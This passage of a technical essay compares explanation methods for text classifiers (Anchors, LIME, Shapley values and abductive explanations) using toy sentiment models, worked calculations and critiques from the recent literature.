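where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A precision of 0.95 requires the mean score to be about 1.64 standard deviations above zero. Adding a positive word to the rule raises the mean and lowers the variance, and a word with a larger contribution does more of both.

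The order can also be explained without the approximation. Take two rules that are identical except that one keeps "great" and the other keeps "cheap", where "great" contributes more. The rules do equally well on copies that contain both words, but when the word outside the rule is missing, the copy that keeps "great" has the higher score. The rule with "great" therefore has at least as high a precision. Likewise, a word that counts against the prediction lowers the score of every copy that contains it, so keeping it can't raise the precision.

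Consider the review "Great food, friendly staff, cheap, but slow and noisy". Suppose "great" contributes 3, "friendly" 2, "cheap" 1, "slow" −2 and "noisy" −1, while the intercept and all other words contribute nothing. The score is 3, so the prediction is positive.

| Rule | Exact precision | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0.938 | 0.971 |
| great, slow | 0.875 | 0.949 |
| friendly, cheap | 0.875 | 0.946 |
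| great, cheap | 1 | 0.990 |
| great, friendly | 1 | 0.999 |

No single word reaches a precision of 0.95, but two pairs do, {great, friendly} and {great, cheap}. Under the theorem, the selected rule is {great, friendly}, because the approximation gives the two pairs different precisions. Their exact precisions are equal, so even the exhaustive version of Anchors picks one at random. The approximation also overestimates the precision of {great}, which would wrongly pass the threshold.

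Five words are far too few for a normal approximation. The theorem's error bound doesn't help much with ordinary documents either. The bound is at least $7.15/\sqrt{d}$ for a document with $d$ distinct words, so it is uninformative below about 50 distinct words, and reducing it to 0.05 would require about 20,000. Simulations by Lopardo and colleagues provide better evidence, showing a very good fit even for fairly small $d$, provided that the rule contained no more than half the document. The theorem also assumes that the intercept isn't too negative.

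### Confident predictions and arbitrary rules

Lopardo and colleagues tested the predicted order on logistic models trained on three sets of reviews, with accuracies between 85% and 88%. They ran the default tool ten times on every review that a model classified as positive, and each time compared the anchor with the same number of top words ranked by $\lambda_j v_j$. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity.

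| Predictions included | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive predictions | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Model's probability below 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Model's probability below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The theorem is a poor guide to what a user will see across all Yelp and IMDB reviews, but it does much better on less confident predictions. A confident prediction can stay the same when many words are removed, so many short rules pass the threshold. If the intercept in the example above were 4 instead of 0, every copy of the review would be positive, and any single word, even "slow", would have a precision of 1. In the shorter companion paper *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) say that the official implementation isn't designed to output the best anchor and chooses at random when several qualify.

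This probably explains most of the pattern. A one-word anchor also has a similarity of either 0 or 1, so an arbitrary choice among one-word rules lowers the average sharply. But confidence can't be the whole explanation, because the overlap on IMDB reaches only 0.59 even for the least confident group. The approximate search may account for some of the remaining difference, since it differs from the exhaustive version on long Yelp reviews.

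Classifiers are confident about most of the clear cases, and in those cases an anchor reveals least about which words the model weighs most heavily. Running Anchors several times on the same document is a quick check. If the words change from run to run, the particular words in any one rule don't deserve much attention.

A similar pattern holds for neural networks. A network has no fixed coefficients, so Lopardo and colleagues replaced $\lambda_j$ with the partial derivative of the output with respect to word $j$'s TF-IDF entry. They trained networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers. Over all positive predictions, the average overlap ranged from 0.68 to 0.76 on Restaurants, 0.50 to 0.60 on Yelp, and 0.45 to 0.63 on IMDB. It was usually higher for less confident predictions.

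They conjecture this because a network is approximately linear near a given input. That argument is not fully convincing, because copies with half their words missing are not very near the original. The measured overlap is better support. The result also held when BERT supplied the replacement words, with an overlap of 0.83 on 50 restaurant reviews. However, the anchors were longer and took ten times as long to compute. All these networks used TF-IDF inputs, so the experiments don't show whether the same order appears in language models that read words in sequence.

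### What a rule leaves open

Often, rules other than the anchor would also have passed. For the review above, {great, friendly} and {great, cheap} are equally valid, and neither shows that "slow" and "noisy" count against the prediction.

Anchors also never tests whether adding a new word changes the prediction, because its default sampling only removes words. Suppose the linear model gives "terrible" a contribution of −10. The rule {great, friendly} still has a precision of 1 for the review above, but the model would classify a review as negative if it contained all three words and no others that affected the score.

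Evidence on how well anchors carry over to other inputs comes mainly from tabular data. Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on unseen records from three datasets, using three types of model for each, and the rules were right 93% to 99.7% of the time on average. The perturbations in those tests drew on real records, so they resembled the new cases far more than a half-empty review resembles another review. The paper has no equivalent test for text classifiers.

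Rare exceptions to an anchor can still matter. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) used logical solvers to check anchors for boosted trees against every possible input instead of a sample. On two datasets, more than 99% of the anchors had at least one counterexample, and on two others more than 80% did. Requiring no counterexamples is much stricter than requiring 95% precision, and some of the counterexamples may be inputs that would never occur, but others are real. In a dataset of animals, the anchor for a pit viper was "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins, therefore a reptile". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, and the model classifies it as an amphibian.

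Two anchors can contradict each other by predicting different classes when both could apply to the same input. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated the tabular experiments from the Anchors paper and found such conflicts for every dataset and model. They made up between 0.25% and 9.4% of the pairs of rules with different predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues had considered such conflicts possible but unlikely, and suggested raising the precision threshold if one occurred.

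Raising the threshold doesn't remove the problem in principle if it stays below 1. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove that if a user knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth, an anchor with precision below 1 places no restriction on the model's predictions for any finite sample of other inputs. Whatever labels are chosen for that sample, some tree produces them and also fits the anchor and its stated precision. The anchor becomes informative if its precision is exactly 1 or if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth. The theorem concerns numerical features, so it doesn't apply directly to deleted words, but it shows how much a reader's confidence in a rule depends on assuming that the model is reasonably simple.

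## Do the two kinds of explanation agree on simple models?

LIME and Anchors both find the right word when a classifier checks for only one, but the two methods often highlight different words when two or more matter, even if the model can be written in one line. Lopardo and Garreau showed this with simple models applied to restaurant, Yelp and IMDB reviews. They ran each method 100 times with its default settings, then compared each word's average LIME score with the number of times it appeared in an anchor.

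They explained only positive predictions. For models that check whether certain words are present, negative predictions would leave little to compare. The model in the running example predicts positive if a review contains "good", or both "not" and "bad", so it classifies "The food was bad" as negative. Deleting words from that review cannot add "good" or "not", so every altered copy is also negative. LIME therefore gives every word a score of zero, and any single word is an anchor with a precision of 1.

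### One condition or two

The simplest model in the series classifies a review as positive if it contains "good". LIME gives "good" a high score and the other words negligible ones, and Anchors returns the rule {good}.

Lopardo and Garreau then applied the running example to the same review. LIME now also gave "not" and "bad" positive scores, though lower than the score for "good". Anchors still returned {good}, so someone who saw only the anchors could not tell the two models apart.

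Lopardo and Garreau had expected the two methods to highlight the same words here, since all three seem important for the decision. In their longer analysis of Anchors, Lopardo and colleagues call the same result "a satisfying property". They prove that the exhaustive version of Anchors selects {good} for this model at any precision threshold, however often each word occurs. When they ran the default tool on four reviews that met two conditions, it also chose the shorter one every time.

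The second assessment seems fairer. The method leaves out "not" and "bad" because it looks for the shortest rule that is precise enough, so changing how it deletes words would not bring them back.

The proof depends on the exhaustive version picking the most precise of the shortest rules, which the default tool doesn't do. This could matter if a review repeats "good". Suppose "good" occurs four times, and "not" and "bad" once each. A copy is negative only if all four occurrences of "good" and at least one of the other two words are missing. The probability of that is 1/16 × 3/4, or 0.047, so even the rule {the} has a precision of at least 0.953 and passes. The exhaustive version would still return {good}, but the default tool could return any word in the review, which would be a defect of the implementation.

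### The word that disappears

More strangely, repeating a word can remove it from the anchor even when the model requires that word. For a model that requires both "very" and "good", Anchors returns the expected {very, good} for "Food is very good!". If the reviewer writes "very" five times instead of once, "very" disappears from the anchor.

To see why, suppose "very" occurs $m$ times and "good" once. Under the rule {good}, every copy keeps "good", and Anchors flips a fair coin for each "very". The prediction changes only if every "very" is lost, so

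$$\mathrm{Prec}(\{\textit{good}\}) = 1 - 2^{-m}.$$

With four occurrences of "very", the rule {good} has a precision of 0.9375, just below the usual threshold of 0.95, so the tool's rule must include both words. With five, the precision rises to 0.969, and {good} is enough on its own. The rule {very} would have a precision of only 0.5, because "good" occurs once and is easily lost. When Lopardo and colleagues ran the default tool 100 times on each version of the review, "very" dropped out of the rule at the fifth occurrence in most runs.

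LIME doesn't have this cutoff. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that it gives equal scores to all the words such a model requires, regardless of how often each one occurs.

If a model requires more than two words, the precision of a rule is the product of $1 - 2^{-m_j}$ over the required words it leaves out. Leaving out one word that occurs five times gives 0.969, but leaving out two gives 0.938, which is too low. Whether a word appears in the anchor can therefore depend on how often the reviewer used a different word.

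Lopardo and Garreau call this "not a desired behavior", especially since the user doesn't control the cutoff. The claim about control is slightly too strong, because the cutoff depends on the precision threshold, which the user can change. At a threshold of 0.99, "very" would disappear at the seventh occurrence instead of the fifth, but no threshold below 1 removes the problem.

The reported precision is still correct for the copies that Anchors tests. But a reader will probably take {good} to mean that "good" is enough for a positive prediction, and this model classifies "Food is good!" as negative.

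### Deleting words or occurrences

The two methods treat repetition differently because LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, while Anchors deletes them one at a time. If Anchors also deleted them together, {good} would have a precision of 0.5 no matter how often "very" occurred, and the anchor would always be {very, good}. LIME also draws the number of deletions uniformly instead of deleting each word with probability 0.5. If Anchors did this too, the precision of {good} in a long review would rise to about 0.67, still far below the threshold, so the anchor would still be {very, good}.

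One can also make the opposite change with LIME's setting for classifiers that use word order, which treats each occurrence as a separate feature. ferret uses this setting. For a long document and a large bandwidth, Mardaoui and Garreau's results imply these scores for the model that requires "very" and "good":

$$\beta_{\textit{good}} \approx 1 - \frac{6}{(m+2)(m+3)}, \qquad \beta_{\text{each } \textit{very}} \approx \frac{12}{(m+1)(m+2)(m+3)}.$$

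| Occurrences of "very" | Precision of {good} | LIME, deleting words: "good" and "very" | LIME, deleting occurrences: "good" | LIME, deleting occurrences: each "very" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 each | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 each | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.50 each | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.50 each | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.50 each | 0.89 | 0.04 |

When "very" occurs five times, each occurrence gets less than a twentieth of the score of "good", and a chart of the highest scores might well omit it. Shapley values do the same if each occurrence counts as a separate player. "Good" then gets 5/6, and each "very" gets 1/30. So importance scores can also lose a repeated word, but its scores shrink gradually as it is repeated more, whereas an anchor drops the word all at once.

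*Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) introduced FRED, which produces both kinds of explanation and so gives another way to check whether they agree. FRED uses one set of altered copies of a text to score each word occurrence and to find a small set of words whose removal sharply lowers the model's output. It perturbs occurrences independently, as Anchors does. An occurrence's score is the average output over all copies minus the average over copies without that occurrence. For the review with five "very"s, with FRED's masking option, "good" scores 0.48 and each "very" scores 0.016.

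On the running example with each word occurring once, the same definition gives 0.375 to "good" and 0.125 each to "not" and "bad". FRED's set needs only one word, "good", whose removal lowers the output most. So even when the scores and the set come from the same copies, the scores involve three words and the set only one. FRED's set is based on the effect of removing words, so it isn't an anchor, but it is short for a similar reason.

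Ribeiro and colleagues defined an anchor's precision relative to any chosen distribution of altered copies, so the definition does not specify how Anchors deletes words. When they compared LIME with Anchors, they said both used the same distribution. The disappearance of "very" is therefore a defect of the usual implementation, or at least a side effect of a choice its developers could have made differently.

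If LIME and Anchors deleted words in the same way, a disagreement between them on linear classifiers would also disappear. Suppose "good" occurs twice and contributes 1 each time, while "tasty" occurs once and contributes 1.5. LIME ranks "good" first because deleting the word removes both occurrences, which contribute 2 in total. Anchors adds "tasty" to its rule before either "good" because it compares single occurrences. If Anchors kept or deleted all occurrences of a word together, it would compare 2 with 1.5 and also start with "good".

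Deleting every occurrence of a word at once may not always be better than deleting one at a time. If a classifier counts how often a word occurs, or if "good" means different things in two parts of a review, scores for single occurrences contain information that a combined score hides. But if a model checks only whether a word is present, deleting one "very" out of five never changes its output, so an explanation based on such deletions will tend to understate the word's role.

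### Two pairs of words

Lopardo and Garreau also tested a model with two equally long conditions. According to their figure caption, it classifies a review as positive if the review contains "not" and "bad", or "very" and "good". Their printed formula instead multiplies the two conditions, which would make all four words necessary. The formula is probably a misprint, because their description of the results fits the "or".

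LIME gives all four words the same score, about 0.3 for a long document and a large bandwidth. If each word occurs once, {not, bad} and {very, good} both have a precision of 1, and no single word reaches 0.95. Anchors has to choose one pair, and the anchor doesn't show that the other exists.

Repeating "very" again makes it disappear, this time slightly sooner. Under the rule {good}, the prediction changes only if every "very" is missing and at least one of "not" and "bad" is missing too. The precision is therefore

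$$\mathrm{Prec}(\{\textit{good}\}) = 1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\,2^{-m},$$

which is 0.906 for three occurrences of "very" and 0.953 for four. In theory "very" drops out at the fourth occurrence instead of the fifth, because "not" and "bad" sometimes keep the prediction positive without it. The default tool may be less consistent here, since 0.953 is so close to the threshold that it takes many samples to confirm.

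If Anchors deleted whole words, it would choose between the two complete pairs at random, however often "very" occurred. It would still return two words where LIME scores four. Whether "very" is missing therefore depends on the implementation, but a pair is missing because Anchors returns a single short rule.

### Words that count against the prediction

The remaining models in the series are logistic, so they add up weighted TF-IDF entries and convert the total into a probability. In the first, the coefficients were set by hand to +5 for "good", −1 for "love", and 0 for every other word. LIME gives nonzero scores to both "good" and "love", while Anchors returns {good}. Lopardo and Garreau consider the anchor correct because they think only "good" really matters for the positive prediction.

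This disagreement arises partly because the methods look at different outputs. Anchors checks whether the predicted class stays the same, whereas LIME normally uses the class probability. Suppose that both TF-IDF entries are 1 and the intercept is 0:

| Words kept | Probability of "positive" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "good" and "love" | 0.982 | positive |
| "good" | 0.993 | positive |
| "love" | 0.269 | negative |
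| neither | 0.5 | negative |

The last prediction is negative because the model requires a probability above 0.5. Deleting "love" changes the probability but never the prediction. With probabilities as input, LIME gives "good" a score of about 0.60 and "love" about −0.12 in a long document with a large bandwidth. If LIME received only the predicted classes, it could not distinguish this model from the one that checks for "good", and "love" would get a score of zero. Lopardo and Garreau define the classifier by its predicted class, but they report a nonzero score for "love", so LIME presumably had access to the probabilities.

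For this model, then, the disagreement would disappear if both methods used the predicted class, but making them delete words in the same way would not reduce it. For other models, a word can count against the prediction strongly enough to change the class. In the review "Great food, friendly staff, cheap, but slow and noisy" from the discussion of linear classifiers, "slow" contributes −2. Without "great", the remaining contributions sum to 0 and the prediction is negative. If "slow" is also removed, they sum to 2 and the prediction is positive. LIME could therefore detect the effect of "slow" even from predicted classes. Anchors would still leave it out, because keeping it can't raise the precision. Anchors omits such words by design, but this means it won't show a user what nearly changed the decision.

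In the last model, "good" has a coefficient of 10, and the other words' coefficients are random draws from a standard normal distribution. LIME gives "good" a large score and the others small ones, and Anchors again returns {good}. Lopardo and Garreau describe "good" as the only word that influences the decision. This is reasonable for a short review, but in a long one, the small contributions can add up. If a review had 100 other words and all TF-IDF entries were equal, their combined contribution would typically be about as large as that of "good". In that case, LIME's many small scores would describe the model better than a one-word rule.

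### Does LIME capture more?

Lopardo and Garreau conclude that LIME can identify all the words these models use, and that on the logistic models it "is able to capture more information than Anchors". This is mostly right for the models in their series. LIME distinguishes the running example from the single-word model, includes both pairs of words and shows that "love" counts against the prediction, while Anchors does none of these.

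But they chose models that test whether an explanation lists every relevant word, which isn't what Anchors is for. Sarpong and Commey treat Anchors as a boundary case in their survey because a rule doesn't give each feature a score. Anchors would do better in a comparison that tested whether an explanation shows which words together are enough for the prediction.

Suppose one model labels a review "positive" only if it contains both "great" and "cheap", and another does so if it contains either word. For a review that contains each word once, both models answer "positive" and both words have a Shapley value of 1/2, so these values can't be used to tell "and" from "or". LIME also scores each word 0.5 for both models if the document is long and the bandwidth large. At the default bandwidth, in a review with seven distinct words, the scores are 0.66 each for "and" and 0.34 each for "or". A user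 would still see two equal bars in each chart, and would have to know the theory to interpret their height.

Anchors distinguishes the two models. It returns {great, cheap} for the model that requires both words, and either {great} or {cheap} for the model that requires only one. A user could not tell from the LIME chart whether the review would still be positive without "cheap", but could tell from the first model's anchor because it contains both words, or from the second model's anchor if it happened to be {great}.

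## Do scores and rules answer the same question?

An importance score and a rule can both be correct about a prediction and still highlight different words. Camburu and colleagues argue that this is because scores and rules describe different things. Shapley values average a word's contribution over many shortened versions of the text, while a minimal sufficient subset is a set of words that is enough to produce the prediction, but would not be if any word were removed. If they are right, better sampling will not make scores and rules agree.

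### Two correct explanations of one review

Their main example is a four-line sentiment model. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good". Otherwise it returns 0.7 if the review contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good", and 0 if it contains none of these.

The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" gets 0.9. Its minimal sufficient subset is {very, good}, because those two words alone also get 0.9 and neither word does on its own. The model never reaches the line that checks for "nice".

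The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.117 for "very". "Nice" has about three times the score of "very", although the rule includes "very" and not "nice". The table shows where the score for "nice" comes from. Added words return to their original places in the sentence, so "very" and "good" always form "very good".

| Order in which the words arrive | Output before "nice" | Output after "nice" | Contribution of "nice" |
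|---|---|---|---|
| nice, good, very | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| nice, very, good | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| very, nice, good | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| good, nice, very | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| good, very, nice | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| very, good, nice | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2.2, and dividing by the six orders gives a score of 0.367. In the last two rows, where the review already contains "very good", "nice" adds nothing. Its whole score comes from versions of the review that lack "very good". But they also show that "nice" would have kept the model's output at 0.7 if the reviewer had left out "good".

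Camburu and colleagues trace the difference to the purpose of Shapley values, which were designed to divide credit fairly by counting what each player could have achieved in any smaller team. A minimal sufficient subset includes only the players who are crucial in the full team.

Some evidence suggests that people find the fair division natural. Lundberg and Lee asked participants to divide a payout among three people who had scored 5, 4 and 0. The payout equalled the highest score. They report that every participant gave the three people 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. Camburu and colleagues object that Lundberg and Lee report neither how many people took part nor what instructions they were given. Even a large study of this kind would show only how people like to share money, and they may want to know something different about a classifier.

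### What each explanation can hide

For the review "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the same model returns 0.7. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". As with "great" and "cheap" earlier, these scores don't show whether the prediction depends on having both words, but the minimal sufficient subset {nice} shows that "nice" alone is enough. With both explanations, the reader could work out that "good" is redundant here but still affects the model's output for other reviews.

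Rules do worse when words cancel each other out. Another toy model from the same paper adds up scores for a beer's appearance, smell and taste, and caps the total at 1. For "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", it adds 1, 0.6 and −0.6 and returns 1. The minimal sufficient subset is {amazing, appearance}, so a reader who saw only the rule would not learn that the model also scored smell and taste.

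The Shapley values do include those words but are hard to interpret. "Smell" gets 0.15, "appearance" 0.12 and "taste" only 0.03, although the model treats the three aspects equally. Camburu and colleagues think that a reader with both explanations could infer that the good smell and the bad taste cancel out. That claim is a little too strong, because the cap means {amazing, appearance} would also be sufficient if the other two aspects added up to more than zero.

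A prediction can also have several minimal sufficient subsets. For example, a model that scores only taste returns 0.6 for "Tastes good, refreshing", and both {Tastes, good} and {Tastes, refreshing} are sufficient. Many methods return only one subset. SIS returns several, but they can't share words, so it would miss one of these two, which both contain "Tastes". The Shapley values are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 each for "good" and "refreshing", but they don't show that either of the last two words is sufficient when combined with "Tastes".

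Deleting words can distort both kinds of explanation. For the smell-scoring model described earlier, "Tastes" has a Shapley value of 0.26 in "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell". Replacing "horrible" with "amazing" lowers that value to 0.02, although the model ignores the beer's taste when it scores the smell in either review. In this example, the minimal sufficient subset {peculiar, smell} describes the model better than the Shapley values do.

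The distortion can also affect the subsets. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the taste model uses the first "amazing". But "Tastes" and the second "amazing" also form a minimal sufficient subset, because the model links that "amazing" to the taste when the other words are removed. The Shapley values are more informative here, at 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

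All these models are hand-written, but Camburu and colleagues expect the same problems in neural networks because networks sometimes learn to rely on simple combinations of words. This is plausible for redundant words and multiple subsets, since reviewers often make the same point twice. The deletion examples are weaker evidence about trained models because they depend on a specific rule that links each sentiment word to the nearest aspect.

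### A probability or a class

Another difference has nothing to do with averaging: as the logistic model with "good" and "love" showed, scores usually explain a probability and rules a class. The "very good" model shows how much this matters. Suppose that it calls a review positive whenever its output is above 0.5. For the review that contains "nice" and "very good", the calculated explanations are:

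| Output explained | "good" | "nice" | "very" | Minimal sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number, 0.9 | 0.417 | 0.367 | 0.117 | {very, good} |
| The class, positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | {good} and {nice} |

Explaining the class instead of the number changes both the scores and the subsets. "Very" drops out of both, and "nice" alone is now enough to determine the class. Comparing scores for the number with a rule for the class will make the methods seem to disagree about "very", but that difference comes from the choice of output. Using the class for both removes the mismatch. The explanations still differ because two words have nonzero scores, and a method that returns one rule will name only one of them.

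### Degrees of sufficiency

When some words count against the prediction, a minimal sufficient subset may not be precise enough to be an anchor. In the earlier review, "Great food, friendly staff, cheap, but slow and noisy", the words contribute 3, 2, 1, −2 and −1, and the prediction is positive if the total is above zero. "Cheap" alone gives a total of 1, so it is a minimal sufficient subset for the positive class. But when copies of the review keep "cheap" and lose the other words at random, only 75% of them are still predicted positive, which is below the usual anchor threshold of 95%.

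A stricter definition requires the prediction to stay the same in every case. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, define a set $X$ of features as sufficient for the prediction $c$ on the input $v$ if

$$\forall x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow f(x) = c .$$

This condition means that every input that matches $v$ on the features in $X$ gets the same prediction. An abductive explanation is a set of features that meets the condition but fails it if any feature is dropped from the set. If words in the restaurant review can only be deleted, {great, friendly} and {great, cheap} are abductive explanations.

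The definition is harder to meet if the inputs can also contain new words. Adding "terrible" would overturn {great, friendly}, so an abductive explanation would also have to include the absence of "terrible". For a real vocabulary, such an explanation could become very long.

Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, therefore relax the condition and require only a probability above a chosen threshold. In their example of a small decision tree, a guarantee needs all three features, but one feature is enough at a threshold of 0.7. The search also becomes harder, because adding a feature can lower the probability, just as {great, slow} is less precise than {great}. A search that starts with all three features and drops them one at a time can stop at a pair and miss the single sufficient feature.

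### Keeping or changing the prediction

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if their values change while all the others stay fixed. The running example, which is positive if a review contains "good" or both "not" and "bad", has two explanations of each kind for a review with all three words:

| Abductive: keeping these words guarantees "positive" | Contrastive: deleting these words makes it "negative" |
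|---|---|
| {good} | {good, not} |
| {not, bad} | {good, bad} |

Every set on the left must share at least one word with every set on the right. If a sufficient set and a contrastive set had no word in common, deleting the contrastive set while keeping the sufficient set would have to both change the prediction and leave it unchanged, which is impossible.

The abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any member would make it miss at least one of those sets. The complete list of either kind of explanation is therefore enough to work out the other. A single anchor is not enough. For example, you can't tell from the anchor {good} alone that the review would stay positive if "good" were deleted.

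Huang and Marques-Silva define a feature as relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, and necessary if it appears in all of them. In the running example, "good", "not" and "bad" are relevant but none is necessary, so deleting any single word doesn't change the prediction. In the restaurant review, "great" is necessary, while "friendly" and "cheap" are relevant. "Slow" and "noisy" are irrelevant in this sense, because keeping them never helps guarantee a positive prediction and deleting them never helps overturn it.

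### Can exact Shapley values mislead?

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the SHAP software's output with true Shapley values, using models small enough to compute these exactly. SHAP put every pair of features in the right order for only 3.5% of 3,200 inputs. Sampling or better algorithms might fix that. But Huang and Marques-Silva also found that even exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones, a problem that more computation cannot fix.

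*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) gives a four-row example small enough to check by hand. The classifier has two features and predicts class 0, 3 or 4.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last row is the prediction to explain. The class is 3 exactly when feature 1 has the value 1, so the only abductive explanation is {feature 1}, and feature 2 is irrelevant.

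In this paper, a feature that is missing takes each of its values equally often, and the model's output is the average over the matching rows. That average is 2.5 with nothing fixed, 3 with feature 1 fixed, 3.5 with feature 2 fixed, and 3 with both fixed. The Shapley values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(3-2.5) + \tfrac12(3-3.5) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(3.5-2.5) + \tfrac12(3-3) = 0.5 .$$

The feature that determines the class gets no credit, and the irrelevant feature gets all of it.

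The problem also occurs with two classes, so it doesn't arise only because the calculation treats class numbers as quantities, which makes the scores change when the classes are renumbered. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* contains a function of four features that can be pictured as a crude spam filter. It flags a message if the message contains "urgent" and exactly two of the words "account", "password" and "verify". A message with all four words passes, and the last three are enough to guarantee that it passes, with or without "urgent". Yet for this message "urgent" has the largest Shapley value, 0.17 towards being flagged, compared with −0.12 for each of the other three. If the calculation treats the words it leaves out as absent from the message, as is usual for text, the values become 0.25 and −0.08, and the order is the same.

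Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features four or greater. They describe the problems as "not at all uncommon" in their experiments, which covered functions of three and four features. For four features, the proof's lower bound guarantees only one function, out of 65,536, for which an irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one. The true number is certainly larger, but neither the proof nor the experiments show how often trained text classifiers have these problems.

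The problem cannot occur in the running example. No word there counts against a positive prediction, so a set of words guarantees that prediction exactly when those words alone produce it. Shapley values based on deletion then measure how often adding a word completes a set that guarantees the prediction, so relevant words get positive scores and irrelevant words get zero. The same is true of any yes-or-no model in which no word counts against a positive prediction. The dispute therefore concerns models in which a word can push the prediction either way.

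### Replies to the objection

The counterexamples do not violate the axioms behind Shapley values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states one of these axioms, "uninformativeness", as the rule that a feature gets a score of zero if it does not change the output on any input. Feature 2 in the table is irrelevant to one prediction, but it does change the model's output, from 0 to 4, when feature 1 is 0. Huang and Marques-Silva quote earlier work on Shapley values which says that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" has a contribution of zero, and the disagreement is largely about how to interpret that phrase.

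Supporters of Shapley values can also appeal to the uniqueness theorem in the SHAP paper. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) also proves a version of it. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that this justification is purely axiomatic and that nobody has proved the values capture anything specific to explanation. Their reply is fair, because a uniqueness theorem helps only those who already want the properties it lists.

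Another common defence is practical success. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) quote researchers who continue to use SHAP because of its "demonstrated effectiveness", its contribution to scientific discoveries and its more than 34,000 citations, and answer that "rigor cannot be established by popularity". They also extend the counterexamples to models with continuous outputs, so the problem isn't limited to truth tables.

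The restaurant review provides a better defence of Shapley values. "Slow" lowers the total by 2, and its Shapley value for that total is −2. The restaurant's owner would surely want to know that "slow" counted against the place. Yet by the critics' standard this score is misleading, because "slow" is irrelevant and should get zero, and because its score is larger in size than the 1 for "cheap", which is relevant. A definition of misleading that covers this score is too broad to show that Shapley values are useless. The example does show that a nonzero score is no evidence that a word helps to guarantee the prediction.

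### Changing the function

In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the critics first suggested that Shapley values mislead because they count some sets of features that an explanation should not consider. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) keeps the Shapley formula and instead attributes the problem to the function it is applied to, which is the model's average output when some features are fixed.

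They propose two main replacements. The similarity function gives the share of matching inputs that get the same prediction, which is the precision of the fixed features. The sufficiency function is 1 if the fixed features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. Applied to the four-row classifier, the three functions give:

| | Average output | Similarity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
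| Feature 1 fixed | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 fixed | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both fixed | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of feature 1** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of feature 2** | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Both replacements solve the problem here. Létoffé and colleagues also tested similarity on six small decision trees known to cause problems. Across 112 inputs, ordinary SHAP produced 43 cases in which an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one, and the similarity version produced none. The similarity version needs only a small change to the SHAP software and takes about as long to run.

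Similarity doesn't help much when there are only two classes, as is usual in sentiment analysis and spam filtering. For the spam filter above, it only reverses the signs of the scores, and "urgent" still has the largest score. The sufficiency function fixes that example by giving "account", "password" and "verify" scores of a third each and "urgent" a score of zero. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's score under this function is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

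This guarantee can make the scores harder to compute. For some families of circuits, ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute exactly, but the sufficiency version is NP-hard, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely to exist. Huang and Marques-Silva had predicted a conflict of this kind in 2023. The 2026 paper describes nuSHAP, which estimates the corrected scores by sampling orders in which features are added. For complex models, it checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, so a set of features can pass even if a counterexample exists outside the sample.

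The paper compares the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on ten tabular datasets and one set of images of handwritten digits, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives the top few features the most weight. The average overlap was zero on the images and below 0.25 on several of the tabular datasets, but it reached 0.84 on the small iris dataset of flower measurements, so Létoffé and colleagues' report of "essentially no correlation" is too sweeping. Low overlap would be expected from two tools that measure different things, and it counts against SHAP only if one already accepts sufficiency as the standard.

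The corrected scores can never be negative, so "slow" and "noisy" in the restaurant review would get zero, just as Anchors leaves them out. This version makes scores consistent with rules by scoring what rules measure, but it loses negative scores, the main information that ordinary scores add.

### Separating sufficiency from necessity

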